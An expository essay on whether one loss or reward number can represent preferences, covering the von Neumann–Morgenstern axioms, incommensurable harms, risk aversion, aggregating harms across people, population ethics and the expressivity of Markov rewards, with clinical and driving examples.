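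The axioms let us measure other harms on a scale where no harm has a loss of 0 and death has a loss of 1. By continuity, some risk of death is exactly as bad as going blind for certain. If the person puts that risk at 30%, blindness gets a loss of 0.3. Health economists use the same procedure in the standard gamble. Independence lets us replace blindness with a 30% risk of death wherever it appears, so a 50% risk of blindness is as bad as a 15% risk of death. We can reduce every lottery this way to a single risk of death, and the person should prefer the lottery with the lowest risk.

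The loss is unique except for its unit and zero point. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Therefore, if death has a loss of 1 and no harm has a loss of 0, a loss of 0.3 for blindness means that someone would accept up to a 30% risk of death to avoid certain blindness, not that blindness contains three tenths of a death.

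The theorem also places no limit on what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can include who was harmed and what would have happened otherwise. If a hospital's ranking of harms meets the four conditions, a suitable loss exists. But meeting the conditions doesn't make the ranking a good one, since someone who thought a headache was worse than a death could meet them too.

### Harms that nobody can rank

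Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but rules out having no view on how they compare. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider impossible to compare.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a man with prostate cancer is choosing between a treatment that may leave him incontinent and one that may cause erectile dysfunction, and he thinks neither is worse. He then learns that the first treatment also requires an extra blood test. If the two had been equally bad, the blood test would make the first one worse, but he may well feel as undecided as before. A single loss can't represent this, because if neither option has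 a higher loss, their losses are equal, and any addition to one makes it higher.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par".

One reply is that one of the treatments is worse for the man, but he doesn't know which. Another is that gaps in a ranking can lead people into bad choices. The man might switch from the first treatment without the blood test to the second, since neither is worse, and then to the first with the blood test, for the same reason. He would end up with an option plainly worse than the one he started with. He could avoid this by remembering what he had already turned down, but his choice would then depend on his past choices as well as his current options.

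A less demanding solution is to use several loss functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that meet suitable versions of the other axioms. One option then counts as better than another only when every function in the set agrees. The hospital's choice between models A and B was similar, because everyone who thought a missed pneumonia was more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm could agree on model B. If reasonable ratios ran from 20 to 500, the functions would disagree and neither model would count as better. The hospital would still have to use one of them, and knowing that the harms are incommensurable wouldn't help it choose.

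### Headaches and deaths

Continuity requires some risk of death to be exactly as bad as a headache that is sure to happen. Suppose that risk is one in 100 million. A death then has 100 million times the loss of a headache, and if losses add up across people, more than 100 million headaches are worse than a death. Many people find this absurd and would say that no number of headaches could be as bad as someone dying.

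The absurd result depends on adding up harms as well as on the axiom. A loss for a whole population could meet all four conditions and still level off, so that the total for headaches approached half the loss for one death but never passed it. Enough headaches would still outweigh a 1% risk of one death, though. If a planner accepted that risk to prevent the headaches on 1,000 separate occasions, about ten people would die, and the same loss applied to all the occasions together would rank the deaths as worse than the headaches.

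A loss function that gives death an infinite loss can't rank treatments that each carry some risk of death. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a treatment with a one in a million risk of death would have the same expected loss as one with a 50% risk. Almost everything a hospital does carries some risk of death, so the loss would hardly ever distinguish between its options.

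A better way to give death absolute priority is to use two numbers. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who meets every condition except continuity can still compare lotteries by expected loss, but the loss becomes a list of numbers in order of priority. Later numbers matter only when all the earlier ones are tied, as with letters in a dictionary. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) apply this to a single outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe option, and prove that two numbers are then enough. The first is the probability of disaster, and the second measures how well things go if disaster doesn't happen.

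In one illustration of the two-number rule, an agent compares danger first and uses reward only to break ties. It gives up a high reward to take a safer path, but takes the higher reward when both paths are equally dangerous. Exact ties are rare in practice. If one route to work takes ten minutes and carries a 1.00 in a billion risk of death, and another takes ten hours and carries a 0.99 in a billion risk, the rule selects the ten-hour route. People who insist that avoiding death always comes first don't live this way, since they accept the small risk of dying on a drive to the chemist for headache tablets.

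Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such rules suit only objectives that nobody can trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. They add that one number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, a car's possible policies might either carry equal risk or differ in risk by at least one in a million, while the benefit of a trip never varies by more than 10. Any penalty above 10 million would then rank the policies in the same order as absolute priority would.

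### Fair chances

Independence is the condition that justifies multiplying losses by probabilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected to it in 1967 on grounds of fairness. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Ben, who will each die without it. The hospital considers the two possible deaths equally bad. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets the dose is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

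An expected loss can never make the coin toss strictly better, because the expected loss of a mixture always lies between the losses of its parts. A common reply is that the hospital has described the outcomes too crudely. "Ben dies after losing a fair draw" differs from "Ben dies because the hospital passed him over", and a loss can give the second a higher number. This is a reasonable answer, but a cost table with one entry for each death would then also have to include how the hospital reached its decision. And if people may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference looks inconsistent, independence no longer rules out any preference.

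### Aversion to risk

Lara Buchak's objection, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), concerns risk to a single person. Ordinary expected utility can explain some caution. Most people would prefer $900,000 for certain to a 50% chance of $2 million, and one explanation is that the second million is worth less to them than the first. Buchak thinks people can also reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes themselves. For a gamble with two outcomes, in which the better one has probability p, her formula is

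value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is an ordinary expected value, and if r(p) = p², the person is cautious.

Suppose a patient values each extra year of life equally and has r(p) = p². She can have a treatment that gives her four more years, or an operation with an equal chance of giving her eleven years or killing her. The operation's value is r(0.5) × 11 = 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, which is less than 4, so she chooses the treatment.

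Now suppose she first waits for a test. There is a 50% chance that her illness is mild, in which case she will live eleven years without treatment. If she plans to take the safe treatment after a bad result, the plan is worth 4 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.75. If she plans to have the operation, her overall chance of eleven years is 75%, and the plan is worth 0.75² × 11, or about 6.19. She therefore plans to have the operation. But if the result is bad, she faces the original choice again and prefers the safe treatment.

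This reversal violates independence, since adding the same chance of good news to both options changed their order. Defenders of the axiom take it as evidence that her attitude is irrational, because she can't follow her own best plan. Buchak's defenders can answer that she was judging her life as a whole, and that the plan with the operation carried less risk before the test than the operation does after a bad result. If this answer is right, no loss that averages over outcomes can represent what this patient wants. Someone designing a system for her would also need to apply r to the probabilities.

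### Adding harms across different people

The patient in the last example could at least compare her own gains with her own losses, but empirical risk adds up the losses of different people. John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), denied that we should do this even with deaths. He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of being saved. He argued that nobody suffers the sum of the five deaths, since each of the five loses one life, as the sixth person would.

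Most philosophers think we should save five people rather than one, but many refuse to add up harms that differ greatly in seriousness. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon described Jones, a technician trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. Scanlon would consider the number of people affected only when the harms are equally serious, or perhaps fairly close in seriousness.

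Alastair Norcross defended adding up small harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He pointed out that few people think a country must lower its speed limit, even though doing so would save lives and the main drawback would be inconvenience to a great many drivers. He also argued from a series of small steps. One death is less bad than some large number of people losing their limbs, which is less bad than some larger number suffering a slightly milder injury, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step must either accept that enough headaches are worse than a death or give up transitivity. Scanlon's defenders usually reject one of the steps, but it is hard to say which, because each compares harms that seem close enough in severity to add up.

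Training or choosing a classifier by its total loss applies Norcross's view. In the earlier comparison for 1,000 patients, classifier Q missed one case of pneumonia and raised 300 false alarms, while R missed none and raised 800. If a missed case is 300 times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 600 and 800, so Q is better. Someone who agrees with Scanlon could object that the patient whose pneumonia Q misses may die, while R's extra false alarms would give each of 500 other people at most a week of unnecessary treatment.

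Norcross's side can reasonably reply that, before the X-rays, nobody knows whose pneumonia Q would miss. If the risks are the same for everyone, changing from R to Q gives each patient an extra one in 1,000 chance of a missed case but cuts the chance of a false alarm from 80% to 30%. A patient whose own ratio is 300 to 1 would choose Q. But this reply depends on equal risks. If Q's missed case always came from people with a rare lung condition, those patients would have good reason to complain, even though the total would be the same.

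Minimising the worst loss that anyone suffers takes Scanlon's side of the dispute to an extreme, because even a million false alarms can't outweigh a slightly more serious harm to one person.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises a theorem that supports adding people's utilities, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It applies when each person's preferences and the group's preferences have utility functions, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member has the same expected utility from both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. It also requires the group's preferences to meet the independence condition, which Diamond challenged with his example about fair chances.

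### An argument from population ethics

Eckersley believes the problem is more fundamental for systems whose decisions affect who will exist. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), he draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy, all at once, a few principles that most people find obvious. In the simplest theorem, welfare is a number that is above zero for anyone whose life is worth living.

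| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| A million people at 100 | |
| The same people at 101, plus a far larger number at 1 | Not worse: the original people gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| The same total number of people, all at 2 | Not worse: welfare is now equal, and many more people gain than lose |
| The same total number of people, all at 3 | Better: everyone gains |

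By transitivity, the huge population at 3 is better than the million people at 100. But many people also believe that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the million people at 100 are such a population, the ranking is circular.

Eckersley concludes that researchers should not use loss functions, or any other objective that ranks every outcome, as the goal of a high-stakes system. He argues that learning the objective from people doesn't help, because their judgements contain the same conflict. Choosing an exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because one will outweigh the other if the population changes enough. Some philosophers give up one of the principles, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a contested answer into a machine.

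He proposes making the objective uncertain instead. One option is a ranking with gaps, where the system may be unable to compare two outcomes. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the others would settle it by transitivity.

The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking must break at least one link in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each link add up to at least 1. In a circle of n links, at least one link therefore has a 1/n or greater probability of being broken, which is at least 25% for the four links here. A system could then act only when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

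Eckersley admits that none of the strategies for acting under this uncertainty is ideal. Doing nothing can also cause harm, and the person the system consults faces the same circle. He expects similar conflicts wherever objectives compete, including in fairness, but the circle in the table depends on adding new people. So his argument has less force for a pneumonia classifier, which makes little difference to who will be born, than for a system that plans health services decades ahead.

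### Rewards for systems that act step by step

A loss or utility function can score a whole outcome at once, but reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards one step at a time. In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that a system receives as it acts.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. The four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantee a number for each complete history of what the system saw and did. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, also requires a fifth condition. Roughly, an event may make everything after it matter less, but it can't change which of two later histories is worse.

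This condition is easy to break. Suppose a patient needs one dose of a drug, in the morning or the evening, and two doses would be as bad as none. The reward for giving the evening dose must be higher than the reward for withholding it if the morning dose was missed, and lower if it was given. A reward that depends only on the present step can't meet both requirements. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) introduced puzzles with this structure, along with efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists. In practice, the problem can be fixed by having the system's description of its present situation record whether the morning dose was given.

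Skalse and Abate identify three broad kinds of task that a Markov reward usually can't express:

- Balancing several objectives: one reward can reproduce the ranking only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. It can't reproduce a rule that gives one objective absolute priority or raises whichever total is lowest, except in trivial cases.
- Avoiding risk: no new reward can make each extra unit of the old total count for less, at least when the system values each later step at half or more of the one before, as nearly all do.
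- Keeping options open: an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" depends on what the system could do, while a reward depends on what it actually does. A reward can express the instruction in one known environment, but the same reward won't work in every environment.

These results require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If developers care only about the best policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, then some Markov reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

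Whether the failures count against using one number at all depends on whether memory would fix them:

| What the designer wants | Would a record of the past be enough? |
|---|---|
| One dose, in the morning or the evening | Yes |
| Each extra unit of benefit to count for less | Yes |
| Any reduction in the risk of death to come first | No: violates continuity |
| The highest reward within a limit on average harm | No: violates independence and continuity |
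| The lowest of several expected totals to be as high as possible | No: violates independence |

A limit on average harm violates independence. Suppose a car is allowed to crash on at most 1% of days. A fast policy crashes on 1.5% and a slow one on 0.5%, so the designer prefers the slow one. If each policy left the car parked on half of all days, the crash rates would fall to 0.75% and 0.25%. Both policies would then meet the limit, and the designer would prefer the fast one.

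### The dispute over whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) suggests that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence. It treats a single reward as general enough to represent weighted combinations of objectives and both cautious and adventurous attitudes to risk.

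Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an intelligent system should have a separate reward for each objective. They note that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three driving policies have these scores:

| | Safety | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Hurried | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. So no weights make the balanced policy best, although most passengers would choose it.

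This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but there are other ways to combine two scores into one number. Multiplying each policy's two scores gives 0, 0 and 16, so the balanced policy scores highest. Silver and colleagues could therefore keep a single number if it depended on the whole trip. The claim about risk is harder to defend for the usual kind of reward, because Skalse and Abate proved that a reward for each separate step can't express the standard forms of caution.

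Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and safety, and the brain weighs them differently as circumstances change, so food becomes more valuable to a hungry animal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize the reward hypothesis in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they concede that having several drives doesn't refute it, because a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. They see the difficulty in drives that act as limits. An animal must gather food while keeping its risk of death within bounds, and this can violate independence and continuity. The best policy may even be to choose at random whether to forage, with even odds, whereas maximizing a single expected reward never requires randomness.

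They add that evolution violates completeness, since nobody can say whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This is less convincing, because the lack of a common ranking for two species doesn't show that either species has gaps in its own preferences.

The most practical argument for separate rewards is that they make mistakes easier to explain and correct. A system with one reward can explain a bad decision only by reporting that the chosen action had the highest score. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a system with separate scores can show which objective it sacrificed, so its owners can change the balance, sometimes without retraining it. Such a system could also detect when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory. If the system had never weighed an animal's safety against production, it could shut down or call a person instead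 of applying weights that nobody had chosen for the purpose. This argument holds even if one number could in principle represent every preference, because the people who choose the number will probably get it wrong the first time.

Developers of language models still mostly combine their aims into one number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that reduce correctness, fluency, safety and users' preferences to a weighted sum, and notes that it is hard to keep one of them from dominating training. If safety has twice the weight of fluency, an answer that loses one point for safety can make up for it by gaining two points for fluency. For control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) instead learns a separate reward model for each objective from people's feedback and trains a set of policies. Someone still has to choose a policy from the set, but they can first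 compare how each one does on every objective.
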